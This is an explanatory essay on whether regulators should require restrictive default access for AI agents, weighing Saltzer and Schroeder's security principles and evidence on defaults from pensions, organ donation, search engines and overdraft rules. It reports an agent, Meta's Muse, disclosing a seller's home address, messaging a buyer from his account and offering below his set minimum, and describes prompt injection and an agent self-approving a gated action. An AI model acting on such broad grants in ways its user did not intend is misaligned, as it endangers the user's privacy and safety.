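# Should regulators require restrictive default settings for AI agents' access?

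## What access an AI agent gets and what a default decides

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions on a person's behalf, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. To do this, it needs access to that person's data and accounts. Its default access is how much it may do before anyone changes a setting. For now, the companies that make agents mostly choose that default, but regulators could require them to make it restrictive.

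A sale on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026 illustrates what such a rule would have to deal with. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's newly released agent, Muse, handle the sale of a computer keyboard. Within a day, a stranger was standing outside his house late at night. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reported for the Associated Press that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse had struck a deal, given the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

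At first, nobody outside Meta could tell whether Muse had overstepped its permissions. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) thought Robb's screenshots were consistent with either possibility, and quoted a Meta executive as saying that in similar reports Muse had always turned out to have followed instructions and asked properly. Robb later traced the disclosure to an "always allow" permission he had granted when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which held his pickup address. He had assumed the agent would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. Muse did not have unrestricted access to his account by default, but when it asked for permission, Robb granted more than he understood with one click. A rule that governs only the default setting would therefore have done little to protect him.

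### What an agent can reach

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts that definition and describes the loop. The software around the model combines the request, the earlier conversation, any stored memory and a description of the available tools into one text, and passes it to the model. The model replies with a tool call, and the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and passes it all back to the model. This repeats until the task is done or the loop reaches its limit.

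An agent in such a loop needs four kinds of access. Data is what it can read, such as mail, files, a calendar and old messages. Accounts are the services where it can act as the user. Tools are the operations it can carry out, such as writing a file or making a payment. Network access determines which outside sites and people it can exchange information with. Robb's sale involved all four. His address was data, the Marketplace profile was an account, messaging was a tool, and network access let the agent reach the buyer. Even an ordinary consumer product can already have wide access. Katie Paul, reporting on Muse's launch, wrote that it can connect to apps including email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and smart-home apps, and that the user chooses which.

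Data differs from the other three in a way that matters for defaults, because a user can disconnect an account and stop further payments but cannot take back what an agent has already read in a mailbox. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history within a second, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. A mailbox also contains messages from friends and colleagues who never agreed to let the agent read them.

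Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a web page, file or message as an instruction. This can happen because the model receives the user's request and whatever the tools return as one text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls language models "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's warning that the problem may never be fully mitigated.

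*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three things that together make an agent's access dangerous: private data, content from outsiders, and a way to send information out. An outsider's text can steer the agent into finding the private data and sending it out. Removing any one of the three blocks this attack. An email account supplies all three, because it contains private information, receives messages from strangers, and can send mail.

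### Defaults, bans and other rules

A default is the setting that applies until someone changes it. A restrictive default withholds access, or limits how the agent can use it, until the user or an administrator loosens the setting. A mandated default is one the law requires but lets the user change.

Suppose an agent can pay with a bank card. Under a mandated default, the agent provider (the company or project that supplies the agent) would have to ship it with payments switched off, but users could switch them on. A ban would keep payments off even if the user wanted them. A disclosure duty would require the provider to tell users that the agent can spend their money, but would let the provider choose the default. A liability rule would also let the provider choose, but would make it bear the loss when a payment went wrong. The provider might then choose a restrictive default, or it might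 decide that covering some losses costs less than annoying its customers. A legislature can combine these rules.

The main advantage of a default over a ban is that it can accommodate people who want different things from their agents. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for a traveller who books through a small specialist agency and too loose for one who never wants those details sent. If the rule is a default, both can change it. However, a default protects only the people who leave it in place or who understand what they are doing when they change it.

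### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

Computer security has had a doctrine on access since 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a tutorial on protecting information in computers. One of its eight design principles is least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Levchenko (2017), in *CSE 127*, was still showing pages of the tutorial to security students.

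Another of the eight principles is fail-safe defaults, which they summarise as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". The system starts by allowing no access and identifies the conditions for granting it. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. When a system that grants access explicitly has a fault, it tends to refuse something it should have allowed, and somebody complains. When a system that lists exclusions has a fault, it tends to allow something it should have refused, and nobody notices in normal use. Much the same applies to agents. Users will notice within a minute that an assistant can't open their mailbox, but they are unlikely to notice that it can read ten years of mail it doesn't need, because it still works as expected.

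Least privilege is harder to carry over to agents, because the access an agent needs changes with each task and a default has to be set before there is a task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep code in project folders called repositories. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising the open issues in a single repository takes two read-only tools. A narrower token would be enough for that job and would have prevented a known prompt injection attack. But the user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that may concern a different repository.

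Agents also don't limit themselves to the tools they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which six chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. Parisel (2026) adds in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that checking permissions one by one misses what several agents can do together. For instance, an agent with no access to sensitive data may have the authority to approve another agent's access to it.

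Saltzer and Schroeder also asked for "psychological acceptability," meaning that the protection should match the user's picture of what it protects, or the user will make mistakes. Robb thought Muse would check first, but that was not what the permission he gave meant.

For another item, Muse suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error. The minimum was an instruction to the model, and a model can fail to follow instructions. Some agents also keep security guidance in text files for the model to read. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model enforces this guidance, so later text can override it. For a legal default to be effective, the software around the model has to enforce it by refusing the access.

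### Six possible defaults

The possible defaults, roughly from tightest to loosest, start with access off, where the agent cannot reach a service until the user connects it. With read-only access, it can view data but not change it. If it must ask each time, it shows an approval prompt before each action so the user can allow or refuse it. A sandboxed agent works without prompts in an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. Nvidia's NemoClaw, for example, puts an existing agent in a sandbox. Under automatic review, a separate model allows or blocks each action in place of the user. With full access, the agent acts without prompts or review.

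All of these exist in some product, though a setting's name does not always match what it does. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without any prompt, and they found no way to set permissions for that browser. When they selected "Needs approval" for a tool in Anthropic's Claude chatbot, Claude approved the creation of an email draft by itself. Defaults also change quickly. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had automatic review off by default when they tested it, whereas Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, notes that Anthropic has now made automatic review the default in its own coding agent, Claude Code, on three of its subscription plans.

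Suppose an airline cancels a flight and the passenger tells an assistant to "sort out my travel refund". The booking is somewhere in the passenger's email, the receipts are in a folder, and the claim form is on the airline's website. The passenger also has a bank card that the assistant could use. The passenger hasn't said whether a voucher would be acceptable instead of cash, whether to pay a fee if someone demands one, or how much of the mailbox the assistant may search.

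| Default | What the assistant can do | What can go wrong | What the user must click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Explain how refunds work and draft a claim from whatever the user types in | The user misses the deadline, or loses patience and connects everything at once | A separate switch for email, files and card before the assistant can use them |
| Read-only | Find the booking and receipts, work out the sum due and write out answers for the form | It reads far more mail than the claim needs | One grant for email and one for files; the user then submits the form by hand |
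| Ask each time | The whole job, one step at a time | The user stops reading the prompts and approves a voucher in place of cash | An approval for every step, perhaps ten in all |
| Sandboxed | Fill in and submit the form, with copies of chosen documents and a connection to the airline's site only | It claims the wrong amount or accepts the voucher, since both happen on a permitted site | A choice of documents and site at the start, then an approval for anything outside, such as the card |
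| Automatic review | The whole job, while a second model checks each step | The reviewing model passes a "processing fee" from a fraudulent email, or blocks the real form | Nothing, unless the review stops a step |
| Full access | The whole job, with no check | The assistant pays the fraudulent fee and sends the receipts to the wrong people before the user hears of it | Nothing |

The table's rows are ordered by how much the assistant does unattended, which is only loosely related to how much harm it can do. For example, a sandbox containing two documents comes lower in the table than read-only access to a whole mailbox, but it exposes less private data. The restrictive settings also have drawbacks. The passenger loses money if a refund goes unclaimed, and if the assistant cannot help, the user has a reason to widen all of its access at once.

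A provider or legislator need not pick the same row for every permission. The passenger might be best served by an agent that cannot use the card, can only read the mailbox and must ask before submitting the form. Muse has a similar design. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a separate system named Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user, and users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta's executives told Axios that they reserved prompts for sensitive actions because people who must approve every small step start approving without thinking, a problem known as approval fatigue.

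Robb's "always allow" changed one service from "ask each time" to something close to full access, with no end date that he knew of. A default therefore also decides how long a grant lasts and whether the user can withdraw it. Michael and Roesner found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, gave users no way to revoke a folder permission within a session, and that the permission was still there if users reopened the session weeks later.

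### Who sets the default

The agent provider is the most obvious of three parties that can limit an agent's access. Another is the platform, meaning an operating system, website or app through which the agent must work. On 2 October 2026 Apple announced new controls in its Mac operating system because, it wrote, agents were reaching mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding". Shortly before, the *Inc.* columnist Jason Aten had reported that Meta's agent Muse was reading notifications on his Mac, including messages. Meta replied that this was possible only if a user had turned on a setting from each company, Apple's Full Disk Access and Muse's Messages connector. Aten said he had granted neither. Websites can impose stricter limits. The restaurant-booking service Resy, for example, says it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

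At work, the employer's administrator can also set limits that employees cannot lift. Parkinson and colleagues base their proposal on this. An agent would normally have a small baseline of access and could borrow more for a limited time, up to a ceiling set by the organisation's security staff. The ceiling would rule out certain combinations of access, including Willison's three capabilities together. A consumer at home has no such administrator and gets whatever access the provider and the platform have chosen.

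A law could apply to any of these parties, and it could cover the initial setting, the click that grants wider access, or how long that access lasts. Which of these, if any, should it regulate?

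## How strongly defaults shape choices

The case for regulating default settings depends partly on how often people keep them. Researchers have measured this in many fields, mostly outside software. Defaults often strongly affect what people first choose, but sometimes have much less effect on the final outcome.

### Retirement saving

Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, a retirement account funded from employees' salaries, often with matching contributions from the employer. Employees used to have to sign up, but under automatic enrolment the employer signs them up at a preset contribution rate and they can opt out. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) compared employees who joined one large company before and after it adopted automatic enrolment. In a later paper, Choi, Laibson, Madrian and colleagues estimated that fifteen months after the change, participation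 had risen by 48 percentage points among new employees. It had risen by only 11 points across the whole workforce, because existing employees still had to sign up.

The default also influenced how much people saved and where the money went. Many new employees kept both the preset contribution rate and the preset investment fund, a combination that few employees hired earlier had chosen. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

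Through the SECURE 2.0 Act, Congress has since required most 401(k) plans set up after 29 December 2022 to enrol employees by default and raise their contribution rates over time unless they opt out.

More recent work suggests that the lasting effect is modest. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (a contribution rate that rises each year unless the employee declines) or both between 2005 and 2011. Each change applied only to people who joined after a certain date, which created a natural experiment at each firm. They compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the changes with 55,937 who joined in the year before. For each person, they calculated the constant saving rate that would have produced the same retirement savings, after withdrawals, by the time the person left the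 job.

Automatic enrolment alone raised that rate by 0.6% of income, or $300 a year for someone earning $50,000. Adding escalation to a plan that already had automatic enrolment raised it by another 0.2% of income, and introducing both together raised it by 0.8%.

The economists' full estimate of the average gain across the nine firms is 0.6% of income. A simpler calculation, projecting forward from the first year's contributions and assuming that 85% of employees would accept the yearly increases, would have given 2.6%. The full estimate is lower because it accounts for what happened after employees' first choice.

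Many employees turned down the increases. At the five firms with escalation, only 40% of those still employed when the first increase was due accepted it. In a larger group of 21 firms, 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. The 85% figure came from earlier research that mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due, and had no data on whether their contributions then rose.

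Meanwhile, employees under the old rules caught up. Suppose a firm automatically enrols Ana at 3% of her salary, while Ben, who joined before the change, does nothing for a year and then signs up at 5%. After one year, Ana is ahead by 3% of a year's salary. After three years, she has paid in 9% of a year's salary and Ben 10%. Choi and colleagues found that people who had to sign up for themselves raised their contributions faster than people whom the firm had enrolled, and that most of the increases under escalation would have happened without it.

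Part of the extra saving from the default disappeared when people changed jobs. Depending on the firm, between 43% and 90% of employees left within five years, and some left too early to keep all of the employer's contributions. When they left, employees took out 42% of the money in their accounts as cash. The default had created many small accounts, which people are especially likely to cash out.

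Nine firms are a small sample, and a more representative one could give a different result. Clients of Vanguard, a large plan administrator, accept escalation more often (about 63% after one year). When Choi and colleagues assumed Vanguard's rates, the estimated gain at the firms with escalation rose by only 0.4% of income.

Users of AI agents have no employer contributions to forfeit, but they can catch up as Ben did. Someone whose agent starts without access to email can connect it a week later, and after a few months their settings may look much like those of someone who started with full access. The value of the delay depends on the kind of access. An agent that cannot make payments for its first month cannot waste money in that month. But an agent that gains access to a mailbox after a month can read ten years of mail at once, so the delay has protected very little of that data.

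### Organ donation

Organ donation is probably the best-known example of a default. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) note in *When and why defaults influence decisions* that teachers often show students a 2003 chart in which sign-up rates reach the high nineties in countries where people must opt out and are far lower where they must opt in. The chart makes the default look stronger than it is, because anyone who does nothing under an opt-out rule counts as having agreed.

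England and the Netherlands moved to opt-out systems for organ donation in 2020. England now treats most adults as donors unless they have refused. The Netherlands asked every adult to register a decision and recorded those who didn't answer as having "no objection". *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dutch registrations doubled from 7 million to 14 million, and that 58% of residents now have an entry that permits donation.

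Donation itself changed much less. In the Netherlands, the share of all potential donors for whom doctors obtained consent stayed at about 35% between 2017 and 2025. The country had a record 360 donors in 2024, but Jansen and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in its overall consent rate. In England, the share was slightly lower after the change than before. England had 1,432 deceased donors in 2019 and 1,207 in 2025.

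One reason is that doctors still ask the family. Dutch families generally agreed to donation when the person who died had registered a "yes". They refused in more than half of cases when the register showed only "no objection", as did English families when the law presumed consent. These families had little idea what their relative had wanted, because the relative had not recorded a choice. Asking everyone to decide also led more people to register a refusal. The share of potential Dutch donors with a registered "no" rose from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025.

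However, *Deceased by default* cites several earlier studies in which countries with opt-out rules had substantially more transplants from deceased donors. Those countries may differ in other ways, such as how their hospitals organise donation. Comparing one country before and after a change avoids that problem, but other things can change too. In England the pandemic arrived at the same time as the new law, and public opinion of the health service then fell sharply. An official evaluation concluded that the law probably hadn't caused the decline in consent. The two countries' experience therefore shows that a large change in a register can leave donation almost unchanged, but not that opt-out rules reduce donation.

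An opt-out rule may also affect decisions it doesn't cover. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* describes an experiment with 1,721 people in Austria and Germany. Those who read about an opt-out system were less willing to donate an organ to a stranger while still alive.

If a regulator judged restrictive defaults for agents by how many users kept them, it would make a mistake similar to relying on the Dutch register. The outcomes that matter are how often agents leak private data, lose users' money or act in ways their users didn't intend.

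### The average effect and why it varies

A meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each study compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), which means the two groups' averages differed by 0.68 standard deviations. If donations to a charity follow a bell curve, for example, an effect of this size means that the average person in the opt-out group gives more than about three-quarters of the people in the opt-in group.

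For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by about 27 percentage points on average. If 40% of people choose something when they have to tick a box, about 67% would choose it when the box is already ticked.

However, the results varied widely. Of the 58, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default backfired. Chance differences between samples accounted for only about 2% of the variation. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White (2021) contrasts this variation with an earlier description of default effects as "both powerful and law-like".

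Three common explanations for why defaults work might also explain why some work better than others. Keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. People may read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. They may also treat the preset option as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how far each study's design relied on each explanation.

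Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. The effort of opting out made no significant difference, but the studies rarely varied it, so this is only weak evidence that effort doesn't matter. Governments sometimes vary it a great deal. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

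Defaults also worked better in consumer decisions and worse in environmental ones. The researchers speculate that people hold weaker preferences about products than about the environment. All these factors together still left most of the variation unexplained. A regulator therefore can't use the 27 points to predict how much default settings for an agent would matter.

Researchers also disagree about whether such averages are too high. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, and a default is one type of nudge. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, 2022) pooled 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43, but it also reported moderate publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none.

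Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many results are missing. The average effect they found was 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. They called the evidence for that group undecided. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the group's estimate was 0.23.

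Some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the correction relies on assuming that the true effects, which nobody can observe, form a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published results are positive, a curve centred near zero implies that researchers obtained many negative results and didn't publish them. But the same data would appear if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. The published results alone can't settle which explanation is right. The methodology blog Data Colada goes further and considers averages across such different studies meaningless.

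This dispute probably weakens the evidence for defaults less than the evidence for most other nudges. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for bias and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, although they warn that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much. Still, the dispute is a good reason to rely less on averages and more on individual studies with large samples, real choices and a plan published in advance.

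### A test with search engines

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on a software setting, the choice of search engine. In March and April 2024 they recruited 2,354 American desktop or laptop users, and analysed the 1,461 who met their conditions and stayed for two months. A browser extension recorded which search engine these people used. Before the experiment, 96% of them made most of their searches on Google.

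The researchers asked one group of Google users which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% switched to Microsoft's Bing. Most stayed with Google even when they were paying attention and switching was easy.

The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. After the two days, the researchers did not pay, remind or instruct them to do anything. Among those who accepted, Bing still had 66% of searches after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the researchers later asked some of the remaining Bing users why they had stayed, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing.

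These people knew how to change the setting because they had just done it. People who have never opened a settings page might be even less likely to change it back.

Allcott and colleagues paid another group to use Bing for two weeks, then had them choose a search engine without payment. Among those who had switched, 33% kept Bing. Since almost nobody chose Bing without having tried it, they conclude that experience with it improved people's opinion of it. Defaults can therefore affect choices by changing what people want, as well as through inattention. Using data from all the groups, Allcott and colleagues estimate that the effort of switching hardly matters, but that 34% of users never consider the choice.

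The experiment also suggests how much a default can harm consumers. In the researchers' simulation, making Bing the default in every browser raised its market share by 39 percentage points but left consumers worse off by $73 each per year, because many who strongly preferred Google never switched back. When they instead simulated a Bing default followed later by a screen where users chose a search engine, Google's share fell by 15 points and consumers were about as well off as before. A restrictive default for agents could do similar harm, mostly to people who would benefit from wider access but never get round to granting it, like the airline passenger whose refund goes unclaimed.

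The participants were younger and better educated than the average American, and all took online surveys for money. The group that changed its default for two days had only 136 people in the final analysis. More importantly, someone who has forgotten about the setting still gets search results from Bing, whereas an agent with a restrictive default stops to ask or fails to do the job, which draws the user's attention to the setting each time. An agent with broad access keeps working, so inattention is likely to preserve permissive agent defaults better than restrictive ones.

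### When a default is likely to hold

Defaults hold best when people have no strong preference. In the search experiment, a $1 payment brought Bing's share to 31% for two weeks, while a $25 payment still left about a quarter of searches with Google. Agent users will usually have a clear preference about the task. Someone who asks an assistant to claim a refund wants it to find the booking, and will connect their mailbox if necessary. But they have probably never considered whether the assistant should keep that access for an hour or a year, or whether it needs mail from before the trip. A default that limits how long access lasts or how far back it reaches should therefore hold better than one that blocks the task.

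Changing a default requires noticing it and remembering to act, which may matter more than the number of clicks. An agent can remove nearly all of this effort by offering an "always allow" button when the user wants something done. Matt Robb widened Muse's access with such a button. If the law required a restrictive default but still allowed that button, users would face little of the effort that keeps people on other defaults. A regulator could require users to go to a separate settings page to grant permanent access, while still letting them approve a single action on the spot. That would make the default harder to leave, but would also inconvenience people who have good reasons to leave it.

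Trust matters because people often take a default as advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted those who set them. If an agent provider explains why it keeps payments switched off, users have a reason to leave them off. They have less reason to take the setting as advice if the provider describes it as a legal formality that makes the product less useful. A regulator can require the setting more easily than it can get the provider to endorse it.

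People are more likely to keep a default when nobody profits from persuading them to change it. In the search experiment, the researchers paid and instructed the people who had switched to Bing for only two days, then watched what they did. An agent provider would have a stronger incentive to get users to change a restrictive default, because an agent that can reach more services can do more and may earn the provider more. The provider also writes the prompts, designs the buttons and decides how often to ask again. American banks were in a similar position when a new rule made overdraft cover on card payments opt-in, and many tried to persuade customers to choose it.

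## Bank overdraft rules and firms that talk customers out of a default

When an American spends more than their bank account holds, the bank may pay anyway and charge an overdraft fee. Banks once decided this cheque by cheque. After debit cards spread, they automated the decision, and customers could overdraw by buying a cup of coffee without knowing it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, reported in *Data Point* (2014) that the median card purchase that led to a fee was $24, and that more than half of the people who overdrew were back in credit within three days. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), the law professor Lauren Willis treats the fee as the price of a loan. A $27 fee on $20 borrowed for a week equals an annual rate of over 7,000%.

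At banks that one federal regulator studied in 2006, the 14% of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid more than 90% of overdraft fees. These customers were disproportionately poor.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, changed the default for overdraft fees. From July 2010 for new accounts and August 2010 for existing ones, banks could not charge an overdraft fee on a cash withdrawal or a one-off debit card payment unless the customer had opted in. Without that consent, banks usually declined the transaction and charged nothing. The rule left out cheques and regular payments such as rent, because consumers had said they wanted banks to cover those. The Fed expected most people to stay with the default, citing research on automatic enrolment in retirement plans.

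It also expected banks to resist. Customers had to actively consent, so a clause in the small print was not enough. Banks had to describe the fees and any cheaper alternatives in a separate notice, confirm the choice afterwards, and offer the same account terms to people who refused. But they could require new customers to tick yes or no before opening an account.

### How banks sold the opt-in

The CFPB's study of overdraft programs (2013) cites a survey in which 41% of community banks said they simply declined card payments that the balance didn't cover. Many other banks campaigned to sign customers up for overdraft coverage. As Willis describes, they sent letters and emails, put offers on cash machine screens, stationed employees beside the machines and telephoned frequent overdrafters at home. Some online customers had to accept or decline coverage before they could reach their accounts,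 and the bank could ask again if they declined. At least one bank paid staff a bonus for signing up people who had overdrawn before.

Many customers misunderstood what they were agreeing to. In surveys by the Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigns against overdraft fees, nearly two-thirds of those who had opted in did so partly to avoid bounced cheques, which the rule didn't affect, and 60% did so partly to avoid being charged for declined card payments, though there was no such fee. Almost half opted in partly to stop the marketing. In a 2012 survey by the Pew Center on the States, more than half of the people who had paid an overdraft fee on a card payment or withdrawal in the past year did not believe they had opted in.

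### Who opted in and what they paid

The CFPB grouped accounts at several large banks by how many overdrafts and bounced payments they had in the first half of 2010, just before the rule took effect. It then compared fees in the two halves of the year.

| Overdrafts and bounced payments, January to June 2010 | Share of accounts | Opted in by end of 2010 | Change in half-year fees if opted in | Change in half-year fees if not |
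|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 11.3% | not given | not given |
| 1 to 3 | 10.3% | 27.1% | +$28 | −$20 |
| 4 to 10 | 5.6% | 34.6% | +$6 | −$114 |
| More than 10 | 3.1% | 44.7% | −$107 | −$453 |
| All accounts | 100% | 15.2% | +$8 | −$12 |

About 85% of accounts kept the default, but most of those had no recent overdrafts, so it made little immediate difference to them. The 85% figure therefore overstates how close the default came to the success of automatic enrolment. About a third of the accounts that had overdrawn or bounced a payment at least once opted in, and the share was highest among the customers the Fed most wanted to protect.

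The overall rate had risen only to 16.1% by the end of 2011. Among accounts opened that year it was 22.3%, and at some banks the rate for new accounts passed 50% in 2012. A trade association of community banks reported an average of about 60% among members that offered the service.

Fee income fell, though not by much. One industry consultancy put total income from overdrafts and bounced payments at $37.1 billion in 2009, $31.6 billion in 2011 and $32.0 billion in 2012. Willis cites the same consultancy's estimate that card payments and cash withdrawals brought in $20 billion of the 2009 total. Even if the whole decline to 2011 came from those fees, banks kept nearly three-quarters of the income the rule had put at risk. But these totals are uncertain. The CFPB extrapolated from the large banks in its own study and got only $12.6 billion for 2011, a figure it thought too low. Lawsuits and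 changes in banks' own policies also affected fees in these years.

### Slippery defaults

Willis calls a default "slippery" when fewer people stay with it than its designers intended. She argues that a protective default is likely to fail when a firm has enough to gain from defeating it, the firm can reach people while they are choosing, the choice is confusing, and people are unsure what they want.

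Retirement saving differs mainly in the firm's motive, because employers and plan managers generally benefit if employees stay enrolled. Similarly, Washington State adds a $5 parks donation to the cost of registering a car by default, and nobody involved gains by talking drivers out of it. A firm also needs to be able to reach people to talk them out of a default. Telemarketers would like people to leave the national Do Not Call registry, but they cannot phone the people on it to ask.

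Confusion and weak preferences can help a firm talk people out of a default, but they also help keep people on defaults that no firm opposes. Someone who doesn't understand a choice tends to follow whatever guidance is available, whether that is the default or a salesperson. In *Rethinking Nudge*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) similarly conclude that people may leave a default without being informed when the options are hard to learn about.

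A firm that runs the process for leaving a default can also use the forces that normally keep people on it to move them off. Banks made it easier to opt in to overdraft cover by providing stamped postcards and a button on the cash machine, while customers who refused faced more sales calls. Banks asked for consent before the rule took effect, while accounts still included overdraft cover, so that refusing would feel like a loss. Their slogans included "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection". They also presented the rule's starting date as a deadline so that customers wouldn't put off opting in.

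Opting in was free and offered immediate peace of mind, while the fees came later, often as a surprise on a monthly statement. The Fed's model form didn't identify which answer was the default, and several banks told customers that most people preferred the service, so customers were less likely to take the default as official advice. Customers who signed up at once never found out what it was like to go without overdraft cover.

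Willis (2014), in *Why Not Privacy by Default?*, applies the theory to firms that track people's browsing, email and phones. Proposals to regulate tracking through defaults were based on the assumptions that people without firm views would keep the default, that only people who really wanted to would leave it, and that firms would have to explain the default to argue against it. Willis doubts all three. She expects too many people to keep a default that allows tracking, because firms will protect it, and too many to leave one that forbids tracking. In either case, people might not know what they had agreed to.

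Her earlier article suggests how websites could defeat a default against tracking. They could ask at every visit, reward people who agreed or turn away those who refused. They could also add a third option that let the sites share the data with anyone, so that tracking without sharing would look like a compromise. Europe's consent banners later provided a rough test of these predictions.

### What the default still achieved

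Willis's judgment that the overdraft default "dramatically failed" the people it was meant for seems too harsh. More than half of the heaviest overdrafters had not opted in by the end of 2010, and their fees fell by 63%. Part of that fall would have happened anyway, since people tend to do better after an unusually bad six months. The CFPB therefore compared them with heavy overdrafters who had opted in, whose fees also fell. The difference was $347 per account over six months. Even this may overstate the benefit, because people who expected to overdraw again had more reason to opt in. But if the default saved many poor households anything close to that amount, it helped them a lot.

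The same data support Willis on why the default failed for the rest. Although all the banks were subject to the same rule, the share of heavy overdrafters who opted in was 66% at the two banks with the highest opt-in rates and 16% at the two with the lowest. Their customers no doubt differed, but a 50-point gap suggests that what a bank did mattered a great deal.

Another objection is that customers may have been right to leave the default. The Mercatus Center's *CFPB Study of Overdraft Program* argues that the agency must weigh access to credit and the other benefits of overdrafts before it finds that consumers suffered harm. Willis concedes that her analysis cannot show whether people who opted in were worse off. Some surely needed cash in an emergency and had no cheaper source. Yet in the Pew survey, more than three-quarters of overdrafters said they would rather have a card payment declined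 than pay $35. Some customers also didn't know they had overdraft cover, so a preference for it cannot explain why they had it.

### Regulating how people leave

If firms use the opt-out process to steer customers out of a default, a regulator could regulate that process. *Regulating Opt-Out* (Ayres, 2012) calls the conditions people must meet to replace a default "altering rules". Some aim to prevent mistakes, for example by requiring clear wording or a test of understanding. Others deliberately make leaving harder, for cases where lawmakers have enough reason to discourage a choice but not to ban it. A rule can also delay the effect of a choice, as cooling-off periods do for door-to-door sales. Ayres compares altering rules with confirmation messages in software, which take users some time but catch some errors.

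The overdraft rule already required a separate step, and the results were disappointing. The separate notice drew attention to the choice, which gave banks a chance to sell overdraft coverage. Letting banks demand an answer from new customers probably made the results worse. The CFPB thinks new customers opted in more often because staff could get a decision in person while opening the account. A stricter rule could have let customers keep the default by doing nothing. Willis thinks regulators should have required this, but doubts it would have been enough. Existing customers who didn't bank online could already keep the default that way, and she thinks many of the heavy overdrafters who opted in were in that group.

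Neutral wording on consent forms might reduce mistakes. In 2017 the CFPB was testing four new forms to replace the Fed's, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues third report on checking account overdraft services* (2017). But a better form has limited effect if a salesperson persuades the customer before they read it. US regulators can also do little to control the sales pitch, because the First Amendment protects commercial speech.

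A waiting period fits the overdraft evidence better because it would have stopped banks from signing people up before they had experienced the default. Borrowers with some high-cost mortgages already had to pay property tax and insurance through the lender for a year before they could opt out. But a customer who needs money for a prescription today cannot wait, and regulators cannot tell from the overdraft figures how many people a delay would have helped or harmed.

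Regulators could instead require consent each time. Some banks already did this at their own cash machines, warning customers of the fee before a withdrawal. One industry consultant predicted that a warning before every overdraft would "effectively kill overdraft services". Willis is less confident that warnings would have such a large effect, because people who see the same question repeatedly learn to click through it.

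Experience with credit cards suggests that reducing what the firm gains when customers leave the default may work better. Congress also made fees for exceeding a card's credit limit opt-in, but regulators capped those fees at about $35 a month. Most card issuers decided that the remaining income didn't justify a campaign to get customers to opt in, and some dropped the fees altogether. Willis asks why a regulator willing to limit the fee needs the default at all. One answer is that a cap reduces the harm to people who leave the default, while the default still protects those who never think about the choice.

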